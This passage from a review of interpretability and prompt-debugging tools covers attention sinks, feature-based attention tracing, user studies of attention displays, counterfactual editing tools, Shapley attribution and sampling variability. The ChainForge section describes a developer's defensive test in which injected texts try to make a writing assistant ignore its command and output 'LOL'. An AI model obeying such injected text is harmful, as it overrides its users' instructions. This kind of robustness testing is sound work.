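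*Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) suggests that long value vectors may be useful to a model. A token that nearly always matters can have a long value vector, so that it contributes to the output even when its attention weight is low. This leaves more attention weight available for tokens whose importance varies.

Multiplying each attention weight by the length of the vector it scales takes little computation and lets an explorer give a better picture of what each head adds. Length is still a rough measure, as it is in InTraVisTo, because long vectors can cancel one another out and the result may have little effect on later layers.

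### Attention sinks

An attention sink is a token that attracts heavy attention despite carrying little meaning. The most common sink is the first token, which in newer models is often a marker that the software adds to every prompt. Vig and Belinkov found null attention to the first token in GPT-2. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* points out that a head's weights must add up to 1, so a head with nothing relevant to attend to needs a sink.

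Larger models attend very heavily to the first token. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) counted the attention heads that put an average weight of more than 0.8 on that token.

| Model | Heads | Share with a strong sink |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5,120 | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,128 | 78% |

In a grid of thumbnails like the one in BertViz, some 12,600 of the largest model's heads would look almost the same.

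One head in Gemma 7B shows how a sink works as an off switch. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends sharply to it. Otherwise it attends to the marker at the start. The apostrophe's value vector is the longest in the example and the marker's is the shortest, so the head adds a lot when it attends to the apostrophe and almost nothing when it attends to the marker.

Barbero and colleagues argue that models need this switch because every attention step blends the tokens' vectors, and too much blending over many layers would make the vectors indistinguishable. One token's influence on another depends on the product of the weights along each route between them. A route through two layers with weights of 0.3 carries 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, but if a sink absorbs most of the attention and leaves 0.05 in each layer, the route carries only 0.0025. When the researchers changed one word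 in a prompt for Gemma 7B, for instance from "greatest" to "best", the change spread much further through the model without the start marker than with it. In small models they trained, sinks hardly formed on texts of 128 tokens and became common with longer ones.

A sink can be essential to a model even though it carries no information about the topic of the text. One of these small models was always trained with a start marker. Without the marker, its sink vanished and its loss, the average negative log probability of the correct next token, rose from 2.69 to 7.56. The typical probability of the correct token therefore fell from about 7% to 0.05%. A user who deleted the marker to check its importance would conclude that it mattered more than any word in the prompt.

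The sink dominates an attention view if it is drawn. Removing it and rescaling the remaining weights to add up to 1 makes an idle head look active. For example, weights of 0.90 on the first token, 0.06 on "nurse" and 0.04 on "doctor" become 0.60 on "nurse" and 0.40 on "doctor". It is safer to hide the sink's lines and leave the other weights unchanged, but even this may hide something useful. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites recent work arguing that the sink holds information about the whole text that affects the output. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) says that research on sinks still lacks definitive answers.

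### Why a head attends where it does

A line from one token to another also doesn't show why the head attended to that token. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic studied this question in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024. They gave it the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which it completes with "Sally". The model attends from the second "Aunt" to the earlier "Sally", but an attention view would not show why it attends to that word.

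Their method first breaks each token's vector into features, which are directions that tend to match a recognisable concept. Because the match score comes from multiplying a query by a key, it splits into a sum with one term for every pair of features:

match score = sum over all pairs (i, j) of aᵢ × bⱼ × mᵢⱼ, plus a remainder

Here aᵢ is the strength of feature i at the attending token, bⱼ is the strength of feature j at the token it may attend to, and mᵢⱼ is how well the head matches the two features. The largest terms show what the head responded to. For "Sally", the important heads responded to features for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues removed the feature for an aunt's or uncle's name from what these heads could match, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts.

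Attention has a causal role in another of their examples. The model answers yes when asked whether a banana is yellow and no when asked whether it is red. Some heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the colour is right for a banana, and others when it is wrong. Kamath and colleagues replaced the yellow feature with a red one in the input to these heads, which moved the attention from one group to the other and changed the answer from yes to no. An ordinary attention view would show users a line to "banana" in both cases, from different heads, but would not explain what the difference meant.

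If a researcher changes a head's attention weights and the output stays the same, that is weak evidence that the head was unimportant. In the "Sally" example, Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of all heads. They suspect that when one head stops attending to a token, a later head takes over, because they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many heads once they froze the others. Their method explains match scores but not how tokens compete in the softmax, and it leaves part of the computation unexplained.

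Anthropic later built these calculations into an explorer. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) used it on the same model and found that a head's behaviour across many texts rarely matches what one task suggests. Earlier research had identified one head as helping to measure the width of a line of text. They found that this head also linked the two halves of split words and of years, such as "1" and "776". The attention patterns suggested that it did this for every year from 1000 to 1999, but when they tested the years one by one, the head attended strongly only up to 1986.

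Another head seemed to link places and people at random. In a text about a trip to Zambia, it attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase, with a weight of 0.87. An earlier head had copied information about Zambia into the vector at "a", and the later head was responding to a country that did not fit. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. They could also predict the head's behaviour on sentences they made up. In 98% of 185 lists of five cities, four from the named country and one foreign, the country's name drew more on the foreign city than on any other city.

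Looking at the line from "Ivory" to "a" alone would not have revealed this. The researchers who had built the tool succeeded by combining attention patterns with features and edited inputs. Their success does not show whether less expert users could do the same.

### SAVIS's user comparison

Seo and colleagues compared SAVIS, their display of attention between sentences, with other tools and with no display. Gemma 7B rated texts 0 or 1 on four aspects of the relationship between an organisation and the public, such as trust. Twenty participants looked for errors in these ratings and revised the prompt to fix them. They spent an hour on 100 public comments about an environmental law and another hour on 230 Amazon reviews. Dodrio, in the table below, is another attention explorer.

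| Display | Errors found, comments | Errors found, reviews | Final accuracy, comments | Final accuracy, reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 1.8 | 83.1% | 83.1% |
| BertViz | 5.3 | 6.1 | 86.25% | 83.7% |
| Dodrio | 6.9 | 7.4 | 87.75% | 84.5% |
| SAVIS | 7.2 | 7.8 | 88.5% | 84.95% |
| SAVIS and BertViz | 8.8 | 9.0 | 91.75% | 87.7% |

Accuracy before any changes was 77.5% on the comments and 82.5% on the reviews, so SAVIS users gained 11 percentage points on the comments but only 2.45 on the reviews, where people without a display gained 0.6. Compared with people without a display, SAVIS users ended up with about 21 more correct ratings out of 400 on the comments and about 17 more out of 920 on the reviews. They also took far less time per error (7.9 minutes against 46.3 on the comments), but this mostly repeats the same result, since anyone who finds more errors in an hour spends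 less time on each.

The tools rank in the same order on both datasets, which is encouraging. But Seo and colleagues report no significance tests and no measure of variation between participants, and they do not explain how they assigned people to tools. If they split the 20 participants evenly across the five conditions, each average comes from only four people. If everyone used every tool on the same texts, people would have remembered errors from one round to the next.

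The accuracy figures are also odd, because every figure for each of the four aspects corresponds to a whole or half number of texts, such as 89.5 out of 100. Averages over 20 people would usually produce other fractions. The figures could be medians, or averages over two people, so it is unclear how many participants each one is based on.

The comparison also can't show whether the attention weights themselves helped, because any display that points people to particular sentences may make them read more closely. A version of SAVIS with shuffled scores would have tested this.

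In the researchers' case study with public relations practitioners, the model gave a comment 0 for trust although the comment's first sentence strongly supported the law. SAVIS showed a score of only 0.06 between that sentence and the final rating. SAVIS reports the largest weight in any head, so a low score is more informative than a high one. Here it means that no head linked the two sentences strongly, although information could still have passed through other sentences. The practitioners then told the model to reason before rating, and accuracy on the comments rose to 94%. But asking for reasoning is a common way to improve a model's answers, so they might have tried it without seeing any attention weights.

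### Five medical experts

Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025), in *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, asked five doctors whether attention highlights helped them. Each doctor sorted 200 research articles by type, such as randomised trial or systematic review. The interface showed the prediction of XLNet, an older transformer, with its probability. In three conditions, it also marked the words of the abstract by their attention weights in the last layer, averaged over heads, using a coloured background, darker text or a bar under each word. A fourth condition had no markings.

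The experts rated the highlights low. On a scale from 1 to 5, the reported averages ranged from 1.57 for bars on broad summaries of research to 2.58 for coloured backgrounds on systematic reviews. The model's predicted probability scored above 4 for every type of article. Bars came last even though people can compare lengths more precisely than shades. The experts probably did not need to read exact values. They also reported more frustration with bars (49 out of 100) than with plain text (28).

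The experts saw a rather poor version of the information, because averaging over heads hides any specialised head and the last layer's vectors mix information from different tokens the most. Their low ratings therefore leave open whether attention weights are useful.

The study yielded 1,000 labelled articles, but from only five people. The ratings are good evidence that these experts saw little value in the highlights, and reasonable evidence that bars are a poor choice, but they don't show what share of doctors would agree. If a quarter of all doctors found such highlights helpful, a random group of five would still include none of them about 24% of the time (0.75⁵). Having each person label more articles would only make the views of these five clearer.

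These ratings also measure opinion rather than accuracy. Pruthi and colleagues' students gave misleading highlights 2.67 out of 4, so a display can earn a fair rating while leading people to the wrong conclusion. A display can also earn a poor rating while leading people to the right one, and Carvallo and colleagues do not report how often the experts chose the right type with each display. Neither they, nor Pruthi and colleagues, nor Seo and colleagues asked people to predict a model's output on new texts, a test that researchers have used for other explanations. The high rating for the predicted probability also needs caution, because XLNet had an average F1 of 0.97 on this task and the experts rarely met a wrong prediction. A number that nearly always accompanies a right answer will seem helpful whether or not it would have warned them of a wrong one.

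## How do input-editing interfaces work?

Input-editing interfaces let users edit an input, rerun the model and compare the outputs. This requires no access to the model's internals, so it also works on models that companies offer only over the internet.

Google researchers built the What-If Tool, which lets users edit an input and rerun the model. People have mostly used it on models that make predictions from tables of data. In *The What-If Tool*, Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues (2019) demonstrate it on a neural network that uses census records to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. For one person with a capital gain of $3,411, the network gives the higher income a score of 0.336. When the user changes the gain to $20,000 and reruns the network, the score rises to 0.991.

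A larger capital gain does not always raise the score. The tool can also find the most similar person in the data who got the opposite prediction. It adds up the differences across all columns, dividing each numeric difference by the column's standard deviation so that differences in dollars don't outweigh differences in years of age. Here the closest match with a high predicted income is slightly younger, works longer hours and has a capital gain of zero. A chart of the network's scores across the full range of capital gains shows why this is possible. The network treats a small gain as a sign of low income and a large one as a sign of high income, while zero, the value in 90% of the records, is not a clear sign of either.

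Wexler and colleagues also describe people using the tool on their own models. One researcher expected a feature to matter, but its chart was flat for every record they tried. They traced this to a bug that kept the feature from reaching the model. A group of MIT students trained a simple model on records of police stops in Boston to predict whether officers would search or frisk the person. They had not planned to study individual officers, but found that changing only the officer's ID reversed the prediction for many records.

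### LIT: choosing what to edit

A sentence can be changed in many more ways than a table with fixed columns. The Language Interpretability Tool (LIT), the source of the earlier gangster film example, combines a text editor with features that help users decide what to edit.

In that example, Tenney and colleagues first searched for film reviews containing "not" and found 56, all of which the model had labelled correctly. This suggested that the model could handle negation, but it might have got them right for other reasons. So they opened the salience map for one review, which shades each word by its attribution score, and used it to choose which words to edit.

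LIT can also generate counterfactual inputs automatically. One generator translates a sentence into another language and back, which usually gives a paraphrase. Another replaces words according to a list, such as "great" with "terrible". Others retrieve similar sentences from a dataset or search for small changes that make the model fail. LIT records which original each new sentence came from. A side-by-side view shows one model's results on two texts, or two models' results on the same text.

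Users can check whether a pattern holds beyond a single pair of sentences by computing accuracy on a slice, a subset of the data that they choose. Tenney and colleagues used LIT to test a model that works out whom a pronoun refers to, on sentences about occupations in which fewer than a quarter of workers are women. When the pronoun referred to the worker, the model was right 83% of the time for male pronouns but only 37.5% of the time for female ones. This is much stronger evidence of bias than one edit from "he" to "she". LIT's interface can handle about 10,000 examples at once.

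### ChainForge: many prompts at once

LIT's examples mostly involve models with a fixed set of answers. Chatbots write free text, and developers usually want a prompt that works for many users, so they have to compare a large number of responses. Arawjo, Swoopes and colleagues (2023), in *ChainForge*, present a tool in which the user writes a prompt with gaps, lists the texts that could fill each gap, and selects the models to test. The tool then runs every combination:

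responses = prompts × models × responses per prompt

In one example, a developer worries that users could hijack the writing assistant she is building. She enters three commands (expand, shorten and rewrite) and four texts that try to make the model ignore the command and write "LOL". Combining them gives 12 prompts, and collecting three responses to each prompt from four models gives 144 responses. A short rule checks whether each response begins with "LOL", and a chart shows how often the attacks succeeded. They succeeded least often against GPT-4, with GPT-3.5 close behind. The rule is crude and would miss a response that put "Sure!" before "LOL", but the whole test took only 15 minutes to build.

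Arawjo and colleagues observed 21 people using ChainForge in a laboratory and interviewed eight who had already used it in their own work. Most people started by trying a few prompts and reading the responses, and turned to automatic scoring when there was too much to read. About half of the laboratory users never reached automatic scoring. People with the same criteria for choosing a model and a prompt interpreted and ranked those criteria very differently. The study describes how people work with the tool but doesn't measure whether they reached correct conclusions about the models.

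### Sequence Salience: finding the part to edit in a long prompt

Any part of a long prompt, such as the instructions, worked examples or background text, could be causing a bad answer. *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience* (Tenney, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) extends LIT to help users find the cause. The user selects part of the output, and the tool shades the text before it by gradient-based attribution scores, which measure how sensitive the selected output is to each token. The tool can score all the tokens from a single run of the model, so it responds quickly. However, it needs the model's internal values, so it works only with open-weight models such as Gemma and Llama 2, whose parameters anyone can download.

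The tool adds up the token scores to get one score per word, sentence or paragraph. The size of this unit is called the granularity of the display. Adding the scores favours long units. For example, a sentence of 20 tokens that each score 0.02 gets 0.4, more than a one-word line that scores 0.3. Tenney and colleagues did not find this a serious problem in the cases they tried, but they did not test it formally.

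The main example is a prompt for recommending dishes. A customer who can't eat eggs asks about quiche, and the model says it is worth trying. The sentence-level display highlights a line from one of the prompt's worked examples, in which a customer who dislikes onions considers onion soup. The highlighted line correctly says that the soup contains onions, but the next line recommends it anyway, probably because of a copying error. The display led the developer only to the right area, so they still had to read the text to find the mistake, fix it and rerun the model.

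Rerunning the model is essential because, as Tenney and colleagues acknowledge, most such scores do not predict what the model will do if the input changes. In another of their examples, a model got a maths problem wrong, and its scores were spread evenly over the numbers in the prompt. After the developer removed some distracting annotations, the scores concentrated on the relevant numbers, but the model still gave a wrong answer.

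### LLM Analyzer: generating the edits

LLM Analyzer systematically edits a text and calculates attribution scores from the results, so it doesn't need the model's internal values. *Understanding Large Language Model Behaviors through Interactive Counterfactual Generation and Analysis* (Cheng, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025) illustrates the tool with a medical exam question, which asks for the best treatment for a pregnant 23-year-old woman who is "at 22 weeks gestation" and "presents with burning upon urination". GPT-3.5 correctly chose the antibiotic nitrofurantoin.

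The user first marks which part of the prompt the tool may change, for example the description of a patient but not the question or the answer options. The user also writes a rule that turns each response into a yes or no, such as whether it contains the word "nitrofurantoin". The user needs to choose this rule carefully, because checking for the word would also count a response that advised against the drug.

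The software then parses each sentence, working out which words depend on which, and classes each dependent word as removable or not. In "intense pain in the neck", "intense" is removable because "pain in the neck" is still grammatical. But "neck" can't be removed without "in", so the software merges the two into one segment, "in the neck".

Next it generates variants by deleting segments according to three rules. When it deletes a segment, it also deletes everything that depends on that segment. It keeps any parts that a remaining segment requires, and it keeps a linking word such as "and" only if at least one of the items the word joins remains.

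In the sentence about the pregnant woman, five segments can be deleted from the core, "A woman presents": her age, "pregnant", "at 22 weeks gestation", "with burning" and "upon urination". If each could be deleted independently, there would be 2⁵ = 32 texts. But "upon urination" depends on "with burning", so these two segments allow three combinations instead of four, and the total is 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24, including the original.

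The user can merge segments to reduce the number of variants, or replace a segment with other wording. Because responses vary from run to run, the tool then runs the model five times on each variant and records the share of responses that satisfy the rule as the variant's outcome.

### From variants to attribution scores

LLM Analyzer summarises these outcomes in one attribution score per segment. It builds on an older method called LIME, which *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes as fitting a simple model to a complex one's behaviour around a single input. For text, LIME creates many variants with words missing, runs the model on them, and finds the numbers that best fit

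outcome ≈ φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + … + φₘzₘ

where zᵢ is 1 if the variant contains word i and 0 if it doesn't. The coefficient φᵢ is the word's attribution score. Variants closer to the original count for more in the fit, but LIME's rule for how much more is a heuristic.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, replaced this rule with one based on Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. To calculate them for a text, one starts with no segments and adds them one at a time. A segment's Shapley value is the change in the outcome when it joins, averaged over every possible order. As a formula,

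φᵢ = sum over all sets S without i of [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

Here M is the number of segments, |S| is the number of segments in the set S, and v is the outcome for a text made up of the given segments. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the segments in S come before i. The Shapley values of all the segments add up to the outcome for the full text minus the outcome for the empty text.

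An exact calculation needs the outcome for every set of segments, which means 16,384 sets for 14 segments. Lundberg and Lee's method, KernelSHAP, can estimate the values from a sample. It fits the same kind of equation as LIME but gives a variant that keeps k of the M segments the weight

(M − 1) / [C(M, k) × k × (M − k)]

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k segments from M. With seven segments, a variant that keeps six of them or only one has a weight of 0.143, and one that keeps three or four has a weight of 0.014. Lundberg and Lee proved that a fit with these weights to all the variants gives exactly the Shapley values. LLM Analyzer never runs the ungrammatical variants, for example one with "upon urination" but not "burning", so its scores are only approximate.

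### Why one edit can mislead

Averaging over many variants is worth the effort because texts often contain the same information twice. For example, "pregnant" and "22 weeks gestation" both indicate that the patient is pregnant. Suppose the model gives nitrofurantoin a probability of 0.9 if the text contains either or both phrases, and 0.1 if it contains neither. If a user deletes one phrase, then restores it and deletes the other, the probability will stay at 0.9 both times. The user may then conclude that pregnancy doesn't affect the prediction, although it accounts for the whole difference between 0.1 and 0.9.

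Shapley values avoid this mistake by averaging each cue's contribution over both orders. If "pregnant" comes first, it raises the probability by 0.8 and "22 weeks gestation" then adds nothing. If "22 weeks gestation" comes first, it adds the 0.8 and "pregnant" adds nothing. Each cue therefore has a Shapley value of (0.8 + 0) / 2 = 0.4.

However, a value of 0.4 doesn't reveal how the two cues work together. The table compares this case with two others.

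| | Either cue is enough | Both cues are needed | Each cue adds a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability with neither cue | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Probability with one cue | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Probability with both cues | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Drop after deleting one cue | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Shapley value of each cue | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The Shapley values are the same in all three cases, even though the model behaves very differently in each. The user needs to see the outcome for each combination to tell the cases apart.

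According to *MinShap* (2026), a drawback of using Shapley values to choose which features a model needs is that a feature can have a positive value even if it adds nothing once the others are known. *The Struggles of Feature-Based Explanations* (2020) compares Shapley values with minimal sufficient subsets, the smallest groups of words that are enough for the prediction. If either of two cues is enough, each forms its own subset, but if both are needed, the only subset contains both. Many programs return only one subset even when there are several, so a user might learn that "pregnant" is sufficient and never find out that "22 weeks gestation" is too.

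### Reading the table of variants

LLM Analyzer displays the variants and their outcomes in a table, with a row for each variant and a column for each segment. Coloured cells mark the segments each variant contains. The headings show the attribution scores, in red for segments that raise the outcome and blue for those that lower it. Users can group the rows by chosen segments, see the spread of outcomes in each group, and open any row to read its text.

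Cheng and colleagues show how an imaginary trainee doctor might use the table to examine GPT-3.5's answer. She first merges unimportant segments, reducing the total from 26 to 14. Without the grammar rules, that would cut the number of possible variants from about 67 million to 16,384. "Burning upon urination" has one of the highest positive scores, and "pregnant" and "at 22 weeks gestation" also score above zero, which agrees with her own view of the case.

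She then groups the variants by whether they contain "burning upon urination" and "at 22 weeks gestation", two segments she considers enough to answer the question. Most variants with both segments have a high outcome, but 20 are below 0.5, usually because the model answers incorrectly despite having this information. Removing "despite taking cranberry extract", for example, can change the answer unexpectedly. The attribution scores alone would not have revealed these failures.

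In a final test, she replaces "22 weeks" with "30 weeks" and "38 weeks". Nitrofurantoin is unsuitable near the end of pregnancy, which Cheng and colleagues define as week 37 onward. At 38 weeks, the model chooses the drug less than half the time for most variants, so it is using the number of weeks. But for some variants it still chooses the drug more than half the time, which would be dangerous in a real clinic.

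### Four questions and a study with eight users

Cheng and colleagues designed the tool around four questions from the question bank by Liao, Gruen and Miller. They recruited eight people aged 23 to 32 through a university mailing list and asked them to rate how well the tool supported each question, from 1 to 5. All eight had used language models, and seven knew other explanation methods.

| Question | How the tool helps to answer it | Average rating |
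|---|---|---|
| Why did the model give this answer? | attribution scores in the headings | 3.75 |
| What if the text were different? | deleting or replacing segments | 4.62 |
| How could I get another answer? | finding the smallest edit that changes the outcome | 4.38 |
| What must stay for the model to keep this answer? | grouping variants to find segments that are enough on their own | 3.62 |

The "what if" question is the easiest because a single comparison answers it, at least if the outputs don't vary too much by chance. The last question got the lowest rating, and one participant said there were too many combinations to explore. Two participants had trouble interpreting the attribution scores, which may partly explain the low rating for "why".

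The study used a question about which Canadian actor starred in a film released on 14 June 2011. To answer it, GPT-3.5 had to combine three facts from the text: the film's release date, Donald Sutherland's role in it, and his nationality. Participants had 20 minutes to investigate the model's answer. They all looked at the coloured headings first. Nearly all then filtered for variants with a different outcome and sorted them by length to find the smallest edit that changed the answer. One participant found that deleting two seemingly irrelevant segments made the model answer incorrectly.

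All eight participants completed the task. On average, they rated the tool 4.12 for helping them understand the model and 3.50 for their confidence in using it. These ratings are opinions from one session on one question, and no comparison group edited the prompt in a plain text box. The study is therefore good evidence that people with some experience can learn the tool in an hour, but it doesn't show how much the tool adds to simple trial and error.

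Six researchers whom Cheng and colleagues interviewed also liked the tool, and one said that attribution scores without concrete examples are not enough for making decisions. The tool's main limitation is that users have to reduce every response to a yes or no, which is easy for a multiple-choice exam but hard for a story or a summary.

### CafGa: letting users choose the segments

Some of the same researchers later built *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), which lets users choose the segments themselves. In one example, GPT-4o mini correctly declines to recommend a restaurant to someone who won't eat raw meat. With one score per sentence, the tool highlights a sentence about steak tartare and another about the customer's tastes. But the first sentence contains two facts, that the chef specialises in steak tartare and that it is the only dish. After the user splits the sentence,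 each part gets its own score, and both turn out to matter.

CafGa also uses KernelSHAP, and it runs the model ten times on each variant. For 14 segments, the standard software would use up to 2,076 variants, or up to 20,760 runs. To avoid long waits, CafGa tests only as many variants as fit within a time limit, so users who choose more segments get finer detail but less reliable scores.

The tool also lets users check the scores. It deletes the highest-scoring segments first and plots how far the outcome moves as it removes more text. If the scores are right, the outcome should change early. A second curve starts from an empty text and adds the highest-scoring segments first, which should quickly restore the original outcome. In the restaurant example, splitting the sentence raised the resulting fidelity score from 0.77 to 0.96. Boyle and colleagues admit that the check is partly circular,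 since both the scores and the curves come from deleting text. Redundant cues are a problem here too. If "pregnant" and "22 weeks gestation" are each enough to produce the outcome, the deletion curve stays flat until both are gone, even though their scores are correct.

Ten people, none of whom had worked with attribution scores before, tried CafGa on five tasks. On a scale from 1 to 7, the six with machine learning experience gave it 5.0 for ease of use, and the four novices gave it 3.0. Yet the novices gave it 6.3 for helping them understand the model, while the experienced group gave it 5.8. People can evidently feel that they understand a model better even when they find the tool hard to use, but neither rating measures whether their understanding improved.

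Boyle and colleagues then showed four other experts ten sets of three explanations, one from a CafGa user and two from the automatic methods MExGen and PartitionSHAP. The experts found the user's explanation the most helpful 64% of the time, compared with 28% for MExGen and 8% for PartitionSHAP. The preference is clear, since chance would give 33%, but it rests on at most 40 choices by four people. The automatic methods often split the text in odd places, which may partly explain the result, because a well-divided text is easier to read whether or not its scores are more accurate. Neither this study nor the one on LLM Analyzer tested whether people could predict the model's answers to new inputs.

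### Unnatural inputs

All deletion methods face the objection that they test the model on text nobody would write. If a program deletes words at random from the medical question, the model may receive something like "A woman at weeks presents upon". Its answer may then be a reaction to the garbled text and reveal little about how the missing words affected its answer to the original question. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists inputs outside the normal range of the data among the common causes of misleading scores.

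There is more than one way to define what it means for part of an input to be absent. One method replaces that part with values from other examples regardless of what remains, while another uses only values that fit with what remains. The two methods agree only if the parts are independent of each other. KernelSHAP usually assumes independence to simplify the calculation, but phrases such as "pregnant" and "22 weeks gestation" are strongly dependent. Deleting "pregnant" also doesn't remove the information that the woman is pregnant, because "22 weeks gestation" still implies it.

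LLM Analyzer's grammatical segments solve part of the problem. Cheng and colleagues generated variants of 5,000 sentences from medicine, law, finance, education and news, and a grammar checker found no new errors in 97.2% of them. Some of their published examples are still ungrammatical, such as "You're losing money in than one way". A grammatical text can also be just as unusual as a garbled one. "A woman presents" is correct English, but no exam question would give only that and ask for the best treatment. A model that has to choose an option will guess, and the guess affects the attribution scores. In the study with the Canadian actor, the prompt included an instruction to answer "I don't know" if information was missing, which at least gave the model a sensible response to an incomplete text.

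Replacing a segment usually gives a more natural text than deleting it. "At 38 weeks gestation" is as ordinary as "at 22 weeks gestation", so if swapping one for the other changes the answer, that is good evidence that the model uses the number. LLM Analyzer can ask a language model to suggest replacements, some similar in meaning and some very different. But the result depends on the replacement, since a model might treat 22 and 30 weeks alike and still change its answer at 38. Replacements can also contradict the rest of the text. For example, changing "pregnant" to "elderly" and leaving "at 22 weeks gestation" in place produces a sentence that is grammatical but medically impossible.

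## How can a user tell the effect of an edit from chance?

The model samples its answers at random, so a user may mistake a chance difference between two answers for the effect of an edit. If the model outputs "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40% of the time, the answer will differ between two runs 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), even if the user's edit to the prompt has no effect.

*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) explains that researchers who collect one response per prompt make the same mistake, crediting the prompt with differences that came from sampling. LLM Analyzer and ChainForge collect several responses to each prompt, which leaves the question of how many are enough.

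### How many runs are enough?

Suppose a user runs the original prompt ten times and gets "yes" in six runs, then runs the edited prompt ten times and gets "yes" in nine. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a gap at least this large if the edit had no effect. The test takes the totals of 15 "yes" and five "no" answers as fixed. There are 15,504 ways to place the five "no" answers among the 20 runs, all equally likely if the edit had no effect. In 4,704 of them, one prompt gets at least four of the five, as happened here. The p-value is therefore 4,704 / 15,504, or about 0.30, so chance alone would often produce a gap this large.

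The same shares become more convincing as the number of runs grows.

| Runs per prompt | "Yes" before and after the edit | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 and 9 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 12 and 18 | 0.065 |
| 30 | 18 and 27 | 0.015 |
| 100 | 60 and 90 | below 0.00001 |

Researchers usually take a p-value below 0.05 as evidence of a real difference. Thirty runs per prompt are enough to meet that threshold here, and 100 runs leave no reasonable doubt. Smaller effects need more runs. For example, a rise from 60% to 70% has a p-value of about 0.18 even with 100 runs per prompt. When the p-value is high, the edit may still have had an effect that there were too few runs to detect.

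A user who tries many edits is more likely to mistake chance for an effect. If 20 edits have no effect and each has a 5% chance of passing the test anyway, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. To guard against this, the user can run the promising edit again and test only the new responses.

For free text, the user can compare whole responses instead of counting "yes" answers. The permutation test in *Don't Change My View* (2025) runs the original and edited prompts several times each and turns every response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The software averages the embeddings for each prompt and measures how similar the two averages are. It then shuffles the responses between the two groups many times and repeats the measurement. If only 3% of the shuffles make the groups at least as dissimilar as the real ones, the p-value is 0.03. The method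 in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) also reports the size of the difference, which matters because with enough runs even a trivial difference gets a tiny p-value. Both methods depend on the embeddings and may miss a crucial difference if, for example, "take the drug" and "do not take the drug" have similar embeddings.

LLMbench can run one prompt between three and 20 times. In Berry's example, the first three responses had 442, 409 and 368 words. Another mode runs a prompt at six temperatures. In that mode, the response to the same prompt shrank from 456 words at temperature 0 to 382 at temperature 2. This 74-word drop equals the difference between the first and third repeats, so the lengths alone don't show that temperature had any effect.

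### Temperature 0 is not a full solution

At temperature 0, the software always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should always give the same answer. Models that companies run on their own servers do not always do so. The servers process many requests together, and the batch size and type of hardware slightly alter the rounding in the calculations. As *M-GATE* (2026) notes, this matters only where two tokens are nearly tied, but picking the other token can change the rest of the response.

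*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that when the same prompt was run repeatedly at temperature 0, about 24% of GPT-4o mini's outputs were distinct, compared with 9% for Llama 3.1 8B. At temperature 0.7, almost every run produced a new text.

When a model's output changes, it often gives the same answer in different words. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote six to 11 distinct versions of a program per experiment at temperature 0. All were correct and differed in details such as comments and variable names. Averages can also be stable, as in *MemCode* (2026), where six runs of a system on the same 1,540 questions differed by at most 13 correct answers.

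Temperature 0 also hides how close the decision was. An edit that lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.51 to 0.49 reverses the answer, while a much larger drop, from 0.99 to 0.51, leaves it unchanged. Users can avoid this problem by reading the probabilities directly, if the model's provider makes them available. The probabilities also vary a little between runs, but *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that the variation is negligible near 0 or 1 and significant only between about 0.2 and 0.8.

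### Prompt sensitivity

Even a difference that is clearly not due to chance may have nothing to do with the meaning of the edited words. Language models can react strongly to trivial changes in wording or format, a weakness called prompt sensitivity. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a multiple-choice question about which animal does not lay eggs. When they changed the heading "Answers" to "ANSWERS", the model switched from the right answer, dogs, to a wrong one.

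They tested 50 open-weight models with five prompt formats that differed only in details such as capital letters and separators. Besides the answers, they measured interactions, the effects that words have only in combination. For two words, the interaction is

outcome with both − outcome with the first only − outcome with the second only + outcome with neither

For the two pregnancy cues in the medical question, this gives −0.8 if either cue is enough, 0.8 if both are needed, and 0 if each adds a share. It therefore separates the three cases that had identical Shapley values. (Qin and colleagues use the logarithm of the odds instead of the probability.)

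When a change of format altered the answer, about half of the important interactions reversed direction. Most of them were unstable even when the answer stayed the same. In the individual cases that Qin and colleagues plotted, 60% to 80% of the important interactions reversed, more than doubled or fell by more than half. Attribution scores summarise these effects, so a display of which words mattered may change when the separator changes, even if the answer stays the same.

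Larger models were less sensitive to changes in format than smaller ones in the same series, and models trained to follow instructions were less sensitive than those that were not. Mixture-of-experts models were more sensitive than models that use all their parameters for every token, perhaps because a new format can send the text to different experts. Adding one worked example to the prompt reduced sensitivity considerably.

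Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer a mathematical account. For two prompts with the same meaning, the change in the next token's log probability is at most roughly

(how sensitive the log probability is to the prompt's vector) × (distance between the two prompts' vectors)

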